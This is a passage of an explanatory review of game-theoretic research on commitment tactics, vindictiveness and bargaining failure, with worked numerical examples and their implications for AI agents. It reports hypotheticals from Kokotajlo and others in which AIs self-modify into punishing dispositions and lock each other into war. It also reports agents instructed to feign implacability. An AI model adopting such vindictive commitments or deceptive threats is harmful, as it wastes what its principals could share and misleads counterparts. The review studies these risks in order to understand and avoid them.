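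Dutta proves that when s is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Above one half, equilibria with impasse still exist, but Crawford found that there are typically also some without it. So stronger commitments can make agreement easier, because a greedy demand is more likely to meet a rival that can't give way. When s is 0.6, for example, a firm that abandons an even split loses the order 36% of the time and averages at most $44,000, so both firms have a reason to stay at $50,000.

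Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in 2008. In their model, both sides decide simultaneously whether to commit to a demand or wait. If only one commits, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both wait, they bargain as usual, which gives the two manufacturers an even split. If both commit to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

When commitments are free and certain to hold, one can work out the result by discarding inferior options step by step, as Asheim and Perea (2017) do in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*. Demands of $50,000 or less go first, because waiting is never worse than committing to one of them and is sometimes better. Any two of the remaining demands add up to more than $100,000, so a commitment can pay only if the rival waits, and then the largest demand pays the most. The only options left are to demand the whole $100,000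 or to wait.

Ellingsen and Miettinen stopped at this point and concentrated on three outcomes. In two of them, one firm demands everything while the other waits, and in the third, both demand everything and get nothing. Asheim and Perea found that stopping there was a mistake, because one more step eliminates waiting too. If its rival demands everything, a firm gets nothing whatever it does, and if its rival waits, the firm does better by demanding everything. Impasse is therefore certain if the firms carry this reasoning to the end. Asheim and Perea also show that a different standard of cautious reasoning allows both waiting and demanding everything, which gives the three original outcomes a better justification.

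The order can still fail most of the time if committing costs money. When committing is free, a firm whose rival demands everything gets nothing whether it commits or waits. If committing cost $1,000, a firm that was sure its rival would demand everything would rather wait. But there would still be an equilibrium in which each firm commits 98% of the time, and the order then fails about 96% of the time.

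Uncertainty removes the tie. Suppose each commitment holds with probability s, and a firm whose commitment fails goes back to ordinary bargaining. If s is 0.9 and the rival tries to claim everything, a firm that waits gets $50,000 in the 10% of cases in which the rival's commitment fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of $5,000. A firm that also tries to claim everything gets the full $100,000 in 9% of cases and $50,000 in another 1%, for an average of $9,500. Trying is also better if the rival waits, so both firms try, and the chance of impasse is s².

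| Chance that each commitment holds | Chance of impasse | Average per firm when both try | Average for a firm that waits while its rival tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $49,500 | $45,000 |
| 50% | 25% | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| 90% | 81% | $9,500 | $5,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each firm would get $50,000 if neither tried. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) reviews the research on such tactics since 2000 and considers its key finding to be that waste can be unavoidable when commitments are costly and may fail.

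### How the result depends on the way commitments fail

Dutta doubts that the commitments in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model are realistic. A ruinous penalty for giving in could force a negotiator to stand firm, but it is harder to think of something that would, with a fixed probability, force the negotiator to back down whatever the other side does. A negotiator who would lose little by backing down can still hold out, and will want to if the other side is about to concede.

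The risk of impasse can disappear if the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, instead of being either zero or prohibitive. A larger demand then leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to stand firm, which discourages large demands. Dutta shows that no equilibrium involves an impasse if both sides face the same uncertain penalty and each observes it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede.

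The timing of commitments also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that Ellingsen and Miettinen's result applies when the parties can attempt commitments only before they negotiate. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a failed round is followed by another with fresh demands, and backing down within a round carries a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. For example, voters might punish a politician for retreating, an employer might punish a delegate, or a negotiator might lose face. Negotiators agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that both dislike. Others may delay, starting with extreme demands and softening them over time.

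In that model, a firm that is less able to back down gets a larger share, and the two firms still reach a deal. If two equally patient firms both face very steep costs of conceding, and one firm's costs are twice the other's, the firm with the higher costs gets two thirds of the money. Anger that makes conceding painful could have the same effect. If both firms then acquired equally angry agents, they would return to an even split and lose nothing, so there would be no social dilemma.

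Weak commitments also do little damage. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as the power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains. With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. In *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) study negotiators who can declare in each round that they will reject anything below some threshold. According to an earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out a member who insists on too much.

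Together, these models show that two parties can fail to reach a deal even when neither miscalculates or wishes the other harm, but they don't establish how often this would happen. When each commitment has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of impasse is 81% in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, but in Dutta's version of Crawford's model it can be 81% or zero, depending on which equilibrium the parties expect. Laboratory experiments can measure the rate of impasse for people under particular rules, but the rate for AI agents will depend on how their commitments work and what they expect of each other.

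### The race to commit

The models so far mostly fix when each side can commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, asks what happens when agents can choose that moment themselves. He is concerned with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them.

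An agent like this yields to any commitment it has learned about. Others can therefore gain by committing before it does, and it can protect itself by committing before it learns of their commitments. Who counts as "first" depends more on what each agent knows than on clock time, so knowing more can be a disadvantage in bargaining. Suppose agent A studies agent B on Monday and correctly predicts that B will make an immovable demand on Friday. A gives way, and B wins because it never studied A.

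Ignorant agents make bad commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying, but use different formulas to decide what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

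Two reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose two AIs with vindictive dispositions have 100 units of computing power to divide, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get. Those maximums are 50 and 100, so they get two thirds of each, or about 33 and 67. If the first AI follows Nash and the second follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, each will regard the other's demand as attempted extortion and think it is only defending itself.

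Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit early makes them act before they are wise enough to see the danger. All would benefit if everybody learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing sooner. In a reply to a reader, he called this a collective action problem, in which individuals commit much earlier than they would if they could coordinate. The social dilemma therefore concerns when to adopt a disposition as well as whether to adopt it.

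The same reader objected that people can't really bind themselves, and that an agent able to do so would be very reluctant to give up its flexibility. Kokotajlo agreed that people can't make arbitrary commitments, but suggested that getting angry and seeking revenge when somebody murders your family is arguably a commitment you made when you were born. This fits the theories of Hirshleifer and Frank. People inherit the desire for revenge before they meet any rivals, so no rival can deter them from acquiring it. A disposition that a developer trains into a model before release has the same advantage, but the developer also has to choose it without knowing which rivals the model will meet.

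Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that AIs are much easier to alter than people, a point Hammond and colleagues also made later. He adds that concern for reputation may restrain AIs less than it restrains people, and that people do fight this way where there is no government. Still, he isn't certain the problem is big.

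### Possible ways out

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent only has to choose its commitment before it looks at the other side's, so it can avoid looking, think for as long as it likes, and then commit. If both sides do this, neither can be bullied by a commitment it has already seen, and each has a reason to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

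The post also proposes a way to keep small misjudgements from becoming disasters. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other takes, and then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They both end up with 47% instead of nothing. The extra punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% at no risk, because at worst it would be cut back to the 49% it could have had anyway.

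Large misjudgements are still expensive. If both AIs in the earlier example demanded 60% under the same rule, each would be left with 20%.

The post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to yield to any rival that made itself immovable without foreseeing the exception. This would spare the agent some fights without encouraging rivals to become immovable, since the exception excludes any that did so to exploit it. But if agents adopt such exceptions, those that commit blindly and early win after all, and the race to commit first may start again. The author still thinks graduated punishment could contain the damage from small overlaps, but no longer thinks it is easy to avoid being influenced by the other side.

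Kokotajlo later became more hopeful for a different reason. People have long dealt with others who could bind themselves by oaths, and their cultures developed ideas of fairness that helped them reach agreement without rewarding exploiters. AIs could learn from that history. If enough agents refuse unfair demands on principle, brinkmanship mostly leads to fights and stops being attractive. A critic replied that exploiters could reason in the same way and adopt their own principle of never softening a demand. Kokotajlo thought several things favoured the fairer agents, but he wasn't confident they were enough to remove the problem. The agents also need to share the same norms, because AIs with different formulas for fairness can still end up in conflict.

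Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider whether highly capable AIs would avoid conflict that all of them regard as damaging. One reason for optimism is that they may be much better than people at making credible commitments and disclosing private information. An AI could, for instance, let its counterpart inspect a copy of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, formalize this idea by letting agents make disclosure conditional on what the other side does. Disclosure would help when a deal fails because one side wrongly believes the other is bluffing about its strength.

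The two AIs that each demand 60% have a different problem, because each may know everything about the other except whether it has just committed. More disclosure would help them only if it arrived before the second commitment. Clifton and colleagues accept that commitment and disclosure alone can't prevent conflicts caused by miscoordination or by agents that want conflict. A vindictive agent that has been slighted wants conflict, at least for the moment. A reader of their work also pointed out that an AI inspecting a copy of its rival needs some way of knowing that the copy is genuine.

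## Evolutionary models: whether vindictiveness spreads and lasts

A disposition can spread even if no principal works out in advance what it will earn, because people copy whoever is doing well and firms that do badly close. Researchers use evolutionary models to study which dispositions would survive this process. These models apply to AI agents if customers gradually switch to whichever agents have made other customers the most money.

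### Preferences that compete for survival

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each player has a fixed way of acting, and the more successful ways multiply. In the indirect approach, players have preferences and choose whatever action best satisfies them. The preferences then multiply according to the material payoff they bring, such as money or offspring. A player who enjoys revenge will take it, but the taste for revenge spreads only if people who have it end up materially better off, on average, than people who don't.

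The worked example in which two agents divide 10 has the same outcome if agents meet at random and the type that earns more becomes more common. If vindictive agents clash 20% of the time, they spread until they make up the whole population. If they clash half the time, they spread until they make up 57% of it. Nobody needs to know how often vindictive agents clash for this to happen, but the population reaches these levels only after a great many clashes.

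Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, models spite with an example. Two people fish in the same lake, and the more one fishes, the less the other gets for his effort. If both maximise only their own payoff, each puts in 4 units of effort and earns 16. Now suppose one is replaced by a newcomer who counts every unit the other earns as half a unit lost. The newcomer fishes harder, the other recognises this spite and cuts back a little, and the newcomer earns about 16.02. Spiteful people therefore begin to spread. But two spiteful people fishing together earn only 14.8 each, while an ordinary person facing one of them earns 15.0, so their share stops growing at about 13%.

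Milder spite does more damage in this example. Someone who counts each unit the other person gains as a fifth of a unit lost does better than an ordinary person, whether the other person is ordinary or mildly spiteful. Mild spite therefore takes over completely, and everyone ends up with a payoff of about 15.6.

Hidden spite doesn't benefit the newcomer, just as a secret bonus didn't help in the duopoly. The other person would keep fishing at 4 units of effort, and the newcomer would earn 15.75. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the same method to people who answer harm with harm after it is too late to prevent it. He found that they can be more successful than people who let it go. He considered both visible and hidden motives.

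### Vengeance in a game of trust

Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh studied vengeance in more detail in two papers. *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2004) sets out the obstacles to the evolution of vengeance, and *Equilibrium vengeance* (2009) works out which populations could last.

Both papers use a game in which an investor decides whether to trust a partner. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the partner can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or betray her, which gives him 2 and her −1. He gains more by betraying her, so an investor who isn't vindictive doesn't trust him, and both get 0 instead of 1.

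Now suppose the investor can retaliate, at a cost of c for each unit of harm she does. If she inflicts harm h on a partner who has betrayed her, she gets satisfaction of v ln h, where v measures how vindictive she is. She therefore chooses h to maximise −1 − ch + v ln h. Another unit of harm brings her v/h in satisfaction and costs her c, so she stops when h = v/c. At that point she has spent ch = v, so v is the amount she is willing to spend on revenge.

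A partner who betrays the investor ends up with 2 − v/c, compared with 1 for cooperating, so he cooperates if v is greater than c. Suppose c is 0.5. If v is 0.3, revenge takes 0.6 from him, and betrayal still leaves him with 1.4. If v is 0.6, revenge takes 1.2, and betrayal leaves him with 0.8. He then prefers to cooperate, so the investor can trust him and both get 1. As in the worked example with encroachment, a vindictive disposition creates a gain that plain agents can't reach.

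### Why a little vengefulness doesn't pay

People make mistakes, however. In Friedman and Singh's examples, an investor who meant to stay out twists an ankle and has to rely on her partner, and a partner who meant to cooperate oversleeps. An investor with a v of 0.3 lowers her own payoff by taking revenge whenever such an accident leads to a betrayal, but she deters nobody, so she does worse than an investor with no taste for revenge. As v rises from zero, the investor's payoff falls slightly until v gets close to c, and then it jumps.

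Friedman and Singh assume that a trait such as temper changes in small steps, as height does, and that each step must be advantageous. Natural selection then pushes a mildly vindictive population back towards zero vindictiveness. A strongly vindictive population could do well, but it is not obvious how one could arise. They call this the threshold problem.

Their 2004 solution is that vengefulness could begin in small groups, where people deal with each other repeatedly. A partner who expects the investor to treat him as he treats her has another reason to cooperate. Let δ be the weight he gives to the next encounter compared with this one. Without any fear of revenge, he cooperates if δ is above 0.5. If the investor has a v of 0.3 and c is 0.5, he cooperates if δ is above 0.29. So even a little vengefulness gets some less patient partners to cooperate, and the investor can gain more from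 this than she loses by being vengeful. Groups can also punish a cheat with little loss to themselves by telling each other what he did. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom told Friedman of villages in Nepal that "jail" cows found grazing in the wrong place and keep the milk until the owner pays a fine, so the village gains from punishing him.

### Imitators

Once partners have learned to avoid provoking vindictive investors, a plain investor can gain by looking vindictive. Friedman and Singh compare her to the viceroy butterfly, whose markings are almost identical to the monarch's. Birds leave monarchs alone because they feed on toxic milkweed, and viceroys get the same protection without eating it. If viceroys become too common, though, hungry birds find it worthwhile to taste butterflies and spit out the bad ones, which makes monarchs less safe too.

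In a small group, people soon find out who really takes revenge. But outsiders know only the group's reputation, not each member's temper, so every member wants the group to be feared but would rather leave the revenge to others. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups solve this by giving lower status, and so fewer resources, to members who are less vengeful than the group expects, as honour cultures do. Groups can also require signals that are painful to copy, such as tattoos, or punish outsiders who imitate them. None of these remedies works in a large population of strangers, and Friedman and Singh leave the mimicry problem open there.

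### The two populations that last

The 2009 paper allows for such a population. Partners see an imperfect sign of whether an investor is vindictive. In one numerical example, c is 0.5, vindictive investors have a v of 2, people act contrary to their intentions 5% of the time, and partners misread an investor's type 10% of the time. The outcome depends on how many investors are vindictive.

| Vindictive share of investors | Behaviour | Vindictive investor's average | Plain investor's average |
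|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.6% | Investors stay out, and partners would betray any who trusted them | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Only vindictive investors trust, and partners cooperate with investors who look vindictive | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| Above 75% | All investors trust, and partners cooperate whatever they see | 0.760 | 0.855 |

The first two ranges overlap because, when few investors are vindictive, the outcome depends on what people expect of each other. In the second row, vindictive investors earn more, so their share grows. The same is true between 13.6% and 75%, where plain investors average zero. Above 75%, plain investors earn more because they enjoy the same trust without spending anything on revenge when a partner makes a mistake, so the vindictive share falls.

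Friedman and Singh find only two populations in which this movement stops because every surviving type earns the same and no other type would earn more. In one, vindictive investors have died out, investors stay out, and nobody gains except by accident. In the other, both types survive and benefit from cooperation.

In the second population, the vindictive type's level of vindictiveness, v, also has to settle. A higher v makes an investor easier to recognise, but each act of revenge then reduces her payoff more. Friedman and Singh assume that the chance of misreading her is 0.5 × exp(−kv²), where a higher k means that tempers are easier to read. If k is 0.5, c is 0.5 and people make mistakes 5% of the time, their equations give a v of about 1.4. About 71% of investors are vindictive, partners misread 19% of investors, and 8% of partners betray investors who look plain. These betrayals reduce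 plain investors' payoffs just enough to offset what they save by not taking revenge, so both types average about 0.75.

If the cost of punishing, c, rises, each unit an investor spends on revenge does less harm, so the vindictive share rises. With c at 0.8 instead of 0.5, about 85% of investors must be vindictive to keep partners honest. If tempers become easier to read, the vindictive type becomes less vindictive.

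This is evidence that vindictiveness isn't a social dilemma in every setting, since the population that keeps it is far better off than the one that loses it. But the population without it can also last, however well people can tell who is vindictive. Friedman and Singh don't prove that a population near the good outcome would settle there, although their simulations suggest it would on average.

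### When vengeance only moves money

A willingness to take revenge creates value in the trust game because it makes cooperation possible. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder known to refuse low offers gains only what the proposer loses.

Such a commitment can therefore evolve without being fair or doing the population any good. A racketeer who burns down the shops of people who won't pay him is also refusing an offer he considers too low. The arson itself earns him nothing, but he makes his living from people knowing he is willing to do it. He may already be richer than the shopkeepers, and each fire reduces what there is to share. Evolution favours his commitment if he gains more from it than he loses, whatever it does to everyone else.

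Whether people can choose their partners also matters. When they can, they seek out people who are committed to repaying trust. But they also prefer to make offers to people who seldom refuse, so a vindictive responder may get no offers.

*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) shows that revengeful responders can sometimes spread even when nobody can recognise them. In its version of the game, the proposer divides 2 units and can offer the responder either half or a very small share. Everybody plays everybody else in both roles, and they know how many players are revengeful but not which ones.

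Suppose the small share is 0.1, and one revengeful player joins nine plain ones. Everyone makes the low offer, since nearly everyone accepts it. The revengeful player refuses it each time, which loses her 0.1 and the proposer 1.9. She averages 0.95 a game, while the plain players average 0.89. In a group of 100, she still averages 0.95, but the plain players average 0.99 because each rarely meets her. With these numbers, revengeful players spread from any starting point in groups of fewer than 20. In larger groups, they last only if enough of them are present at the start to make fair offers the better choice.

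The revengeful player wins in the small group only because she loses less than the others. Once fair offers become universal, players average 1 a game, the same as when everyone was plain and accepted low offers. The result could apply to the few companies that train the leading AI models if a company's survival depends on how it does compared with the others. It gives a company that cares only about the size of its own profit no reason to take revenge.

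*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models two types of agents. Obstinate agents demand the same amount from everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the other side to do. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split.

In the example of the two manufacturers who can save $100,000, such agents are hard to displace. If everyone insists on $50,000, an agent that demands $70,000 never gets a deal, and one that settles for less gains nothing by it. The agents that insist on half also lose nothing when they meet each other. So if evolution works as it does in this model, the vindictive agents that last take offence only at less than an equal share, and they cause no social dilemma.

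That changes when the amount to be divided is uncertain enough. An agent with a fixed demand may then ask for more than there is to share, while sophisticated agents survive because they can adjust their demands. But greedy agents can exploit this flexibility. Suppose the sum is $100,000, and sophisticated agents split it evenly with each other but yield to greedy agents that demand $70,000. In a population of these two types, the greedy agents spread until they make up 40%. Both types then average $42,000, and 16% of deals fail.

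### Why a bad outcome may not last

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves that when players can observe each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable. This is the main theoretical objection to the idea that evolution could trap everyone in wasteful vindictiveness. If two vindictive agents regularly waste part of what they could share, some other type of agent should be able to displace them.

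In the lake example, suppose that everyone has become mildly spiteful and earns about 15.6. Then a few people arrive who are equally content with any level of fishing effort. When a newcomer meets a spiteful person, he fishes exactly as hard as that person, and both earn 15.6. When two newcomers recognise each other, they both hold back to 3.33 units of effort, which is best for the pair, and earn 16.7 each. The newcomers never earn less than the spiteful people and sometimes earn more, so they spread, however few they are at first.

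This depends on people being able to have a wide range of preferences. In the model by Heifetz and colleagues, where mild spite wins, people differ only in how much they care about the other's payoff. Nobody in it can be spiteful to spiteful people but considerate to their own kind, so the population can't escape spite this way. The newcomers must also settle on the better outcome when they meet each other, which their preferences don't guarantee.

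The other requirement is that players can see each other's preferences. When preferences are completely hidden, Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, where no player could earn more by changing only his own action. Every strict equilibrium, where any such change would make the player worse off, is then stable, even if it is wasteful. Even slight observability can upset a wasteful strict equilibrium. But vindictiveness that nobody can see wins no concessions. The dilemma is therefore most plausible when others can recognise a vindictive agent but cooperative agents can't reliably recognise each other, or when nobody has yet developed an agent that treats vindictive and cooperative agents differently.

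The argument requires a newcomer like the discriminating agent from the worked example, which is vindictive towards vindictive agents but peaceful with its own kind. If this agent's complexity doesn't lower its principal's payoff, it can spread from any starting share. If its complexity lowers that payoff by 0.5, it earns more than ordinary vindictive agents only once it makes up about 36% of the population. It is also vulnerable to mimicry. An ordinary vindictive agent that passes for a discriminating one gets 7, and the agent it fools gets 3.

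Efficiency here counts only the players' own payoffs, so newcomers in the duopoly would escape by colluding at the buyers' expense.

### An AI that cannot cheat

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines the opposite kind of commitment to vindictiveness, in which an AI gains from being unable to cheat rather than from being unable to give in. In the model, people use AI agents to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each person chooses between an unrestricted AI and a "moral" one that can only cooperate, and can see which AI the other person has chosen.

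In the paper's example, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 but defect if they expect the other player to. Nobody can tell which type anyone else is. Without AI, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. The moral AI lowers this threshold to just over a sixth, because a conditional cooperator who meets someone using it knows that cooperation is safe.

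Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, everybody defects and gets a payoff of 1. When the moral AI becomes available, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and their type now averages a material payoff of about 1.3. Selfish people average about 2.1, because they can exploit everyone who uses the moral AI. Both types gain, but the selfish type gains more and so becomes more common. As the share of conditional cooperators falls towards a sixth, fewer of them adopt the moral AI, until nobody uses it and everyone gets 1 again. If nobody had introduced the AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

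The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour AIs without moral constraints, because they can behave well when it helps them and otherwise do as they like. Ao and Wu also predict that the constrained AI disappears. In their model, people want it because of its constraint, but its success changes the population in a way that makes it disappear.

This process stops earlier if people see the other side's AI only some of the time. If they see it half the time, adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. Loosening the constraint slightly has the opposite effect. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect one time in five, others still find it worthwhile to cooperate, and the user can sometimes exploit them. People then keep adopting it until conditional cooperators fall to about 14% of the population.

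Letting people refuse to interact can prevent the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people adopt it too because otherwise no one would cooperate with them, and everyone gets a payoff of 3. But in other equilibria, selfish people still do better and conditional cooperators can still decline.

Vindictive AIs also lose their advantage as they spread, because they displace the plain agents that give way to them. But they don't disappear if they rarely clash with each other. In the worked example with a 20% chance of a clash, a principal who switched back to a plain agent would do worse, so vindictive agents remain in use after their original advantage has gone.

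### Dispositions installed by design

Friedman and Singh's threshold problem exists because temper changes in small steps. A developer can skip these steps by releasing an agent that is already vindictive enough to deter betrayal. But others also have to recognise it as vindictive, which creates a second threshold, in the number of vindictive agents.

In the 2009 example, partners misread 10% of investors. If only 1% of investors are vindictive, most of those who look vindictive are therefore plain, and a partner who expects all types to trust at the same rate does better to betray even those who look vindictive. He starts to take the signs seriously when about 3.6% of investors are vindictive, or about 0.3% if partners misread only 1% of investors. A single user who installs a vindictive agent may therefore gain nothing, but a provider that changes many customers' agents at once could pass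 the second threshold immediately, as could a user whose agent others can inspect.

AI may make vindictiveness easier to mimic, because a user could tell an agent that isn't vindictive to sound implacable but accept whatever it is offered. Once others began to defy such threats, the agents that really were vindictive would have to carry out more of theirs.

Faking vindictiveness could become harder. In Ao and Wu's model, a selfish person can imitate a conditional cooperator's choice of the moral AI only by using that AI and accepting its constraint. Similarly, nobody could signal vindictiveness with a verified vindictive agent without being bound by its disposition. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, which requires each agent to publish a card listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify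 how the agent will behave. People can sometimes also guess which model they are dealing with from its writing style, but they still wouldn't know what its user has told it to do.

Better verification would make vindictive agents more credible, but it would also help cooperative agents recognise each other, as Dekel and colleagues' argument requires. Developers could build these cooperative agents deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear by chance, but they might not do so early enough if the agents cost extra to run.

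## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the models so far assume that a plain agent gives way when it sees that the other side won't. In laboratory experiments, many people hold out even when doing so loses them money. Committing to a tough position or sending an aggressive delegate therefore gains less against them than theory predicts, and sometimes nothing.

### Committing before an ultimatum

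In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, play versions of the ultimatum game with 12 euros to divide. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new partner in each round.

A third of the students played without commitments. Their responders set the lowest offer they would accept, but proposers couldn't see it. In another group, responders could commit to refusing any offer below a certain amount, and proposers saw that amount before making an offer. In the remaining group, both sides could commit at the same time. Commitments were free and couldn't be revoked.

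If everyone cared only about money, a responder who couldn't commit to a demand would accept an offer of zero, while one who could would demand 10 euros and get it. Letting proposers commit too shouldn't change this, because a proposer does at least as well by waiting to see the responder's commitment and claiming whatever is left.

| Who can commit | Predicted payoffs (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoffs by the last round (proposer, responder) |
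|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 and 0 | 5.9 and 3.6 |
| Responder only | 2 and 10 | 5.7 and 5.9 |
| Both | 2 and 10 | 6.1 and 6.0 |

The estimates come from a statistical model, which is why the last pair adds up to slightly more than 12.

Committing alone raised the responder's payoff by more than 2 euros but cost the proposer almost nothing, because the responder's gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. By the last round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when responders could commit than when nobody could, and about 26 points more likely when both sides could. Nearly every pair with commitments agreed by then, so roughly a quarter of the pairs without them must still have been failing to agree. Experienced proposers in the plain ultimatum game asked for more than half about 80% of the time, and without a visible commitment they had to guess what the responder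 would accept.

Responders also asked for much less than they could have. None of them committed to 10 euros, although seven proposers in the ultimatum game tried to keep at least that much for themselves. When only responders could commit, about 80% of their later commitments were to 5 or 6 euros, and about a fifth were higher. When both sides could commit, nearly all commitments were eventually to 5 or 6 euros, and the two sides' demands were almost always compatible. Joint commitment therefore did no lasting harm, but it took practice, with agreement becoming about two percentage points more likely each round. Parties who meet only once, or who use a new kind of agent, won't have had that practice.

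Chlaß and Miettinen think responders held back because proposers would have resented a larger demand. In one version of their explanation, a proposer who faces a demand for more than half counts each euro the responder gets as two thirds of a euro lost. If the responder commits to 7 euros, a deal is worth 5 − (2/3 × 7), or about 0.33 euros, to the proposer, who therefore prefers the 2 euros from no deal. A demand for 6 provokes no resentment, so the proposer accepts it. On this explanation, the proposers were already somewhat vindictive, which made greedy demands unprofitable.

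Players in the experiment could settle on an obvious equal split, and no commitment could fail, so it doesn't test the models in which uncertain commitments make large demands attractive. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong, in which responders chose both a demand and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the demand credible, but responders often chose a lower penalty. Knowing what the proposer had committed to didn't change the responders' own commitments, so the risk of an impasse apparently didn't restrain them.

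### Hiring somebody else to bargain

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game use delegates. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegation benefited whichever side used it.

The theory of strategic delegation predicts this result for responders. But proposers also got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though a delegate adds no commitment to an offer that is already final. Responders may have been less willing to punish a greedy proposer when refusing would also hurt an innocent delegate, which would explain some of the benefit of delegation.

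Hidden delegates had the opposite effect for responders. Proposers expected an unseen delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer, so they offered less. In the duopoly example, a secret bonus hurt the owner because the rival didn't react to it, whereas here the proposers reacted to the hidden delegate by lowering their offers. A user who secretly gives an AI agent a vindictive disposition could have the same problem if others expect AI agents to be accommodating.

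### Owners who turned down the aggressive contract

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the duopoly model with 72 students in Berlin, who played the owners and managers of competing firms. The market was the duopoly described earlier with all quantities doubled, so profits were four times as large. In each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract that rewarded managers for profit and one that added a bonus for sales. Everybody saw the contracts before the managers decided how much to produce.

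An earlier version of the paper, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, gives the payoffs. If managers behaved as theory predicts, an owner who was the only one to choose the sales bonus would earn 450 points instead of 400. The choice of contract would be the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, so both owners should choose the bonus.

Owners chose the aggressive contract in only 18%, 16% and 27% of cases in the experiment's three versions, which differed in whether the same firms kept meeting and how often the managers chose their output. In one version where firms met new rivals every year, none of the 12 owners chose it in the last five years.

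Ordinary cooperativeness explains only part of this. In an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that Huck and colleagues cite, people cooperated about 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% of the time with a fixed one, and cooperation declined as they gained experience. Owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment chose the profit contract much more often than that, even with changing rivals, and their use of it didn't fall significantly over time.

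The dilemma disappeared because the managers' behaviour made it unprofitable for one owner alone to adopt the sales bonus. Theory predicted that if only one manager had the bonus, that manager would produce 28 units and the other would cut back to 16. In fact, managers without the bonus produced 21 to 23 on average, and those with it produced only 24 to 26. In the version where the same firms kept meeting, an owner who alone chose the bonus averaged 293 points instead of 450. The owner would have done better with the profit contract, whatever the rival chose.

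Resisting an aggressive rival cost a manager fairly little pay. If the rival produced 28, a manager who produced 24 instead of 16 cut her own pay from 33 points to 26, but she also cut the rival manager's pay from 67 to 38 and the rival firm's profit from 450 to 220. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers resisted because they disliked being worse off than their rivals. Hope of future gains can't fully explain their resistance, because they also resisted in the version where they made only one decision before meeting a new rival.

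So the owners got some deterrence without any special contract, because their managers were people and would retaliate at a loss. An AI manager that did exactly what a profit contract rewarded would have cut its output to 16, and the owner who used the aggressive contract would then have earned 450. If developers build agents that follow their contracts more strictly than people do, they may bring back a dilemma that human managers removed.

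### Principals who chose hostile agents

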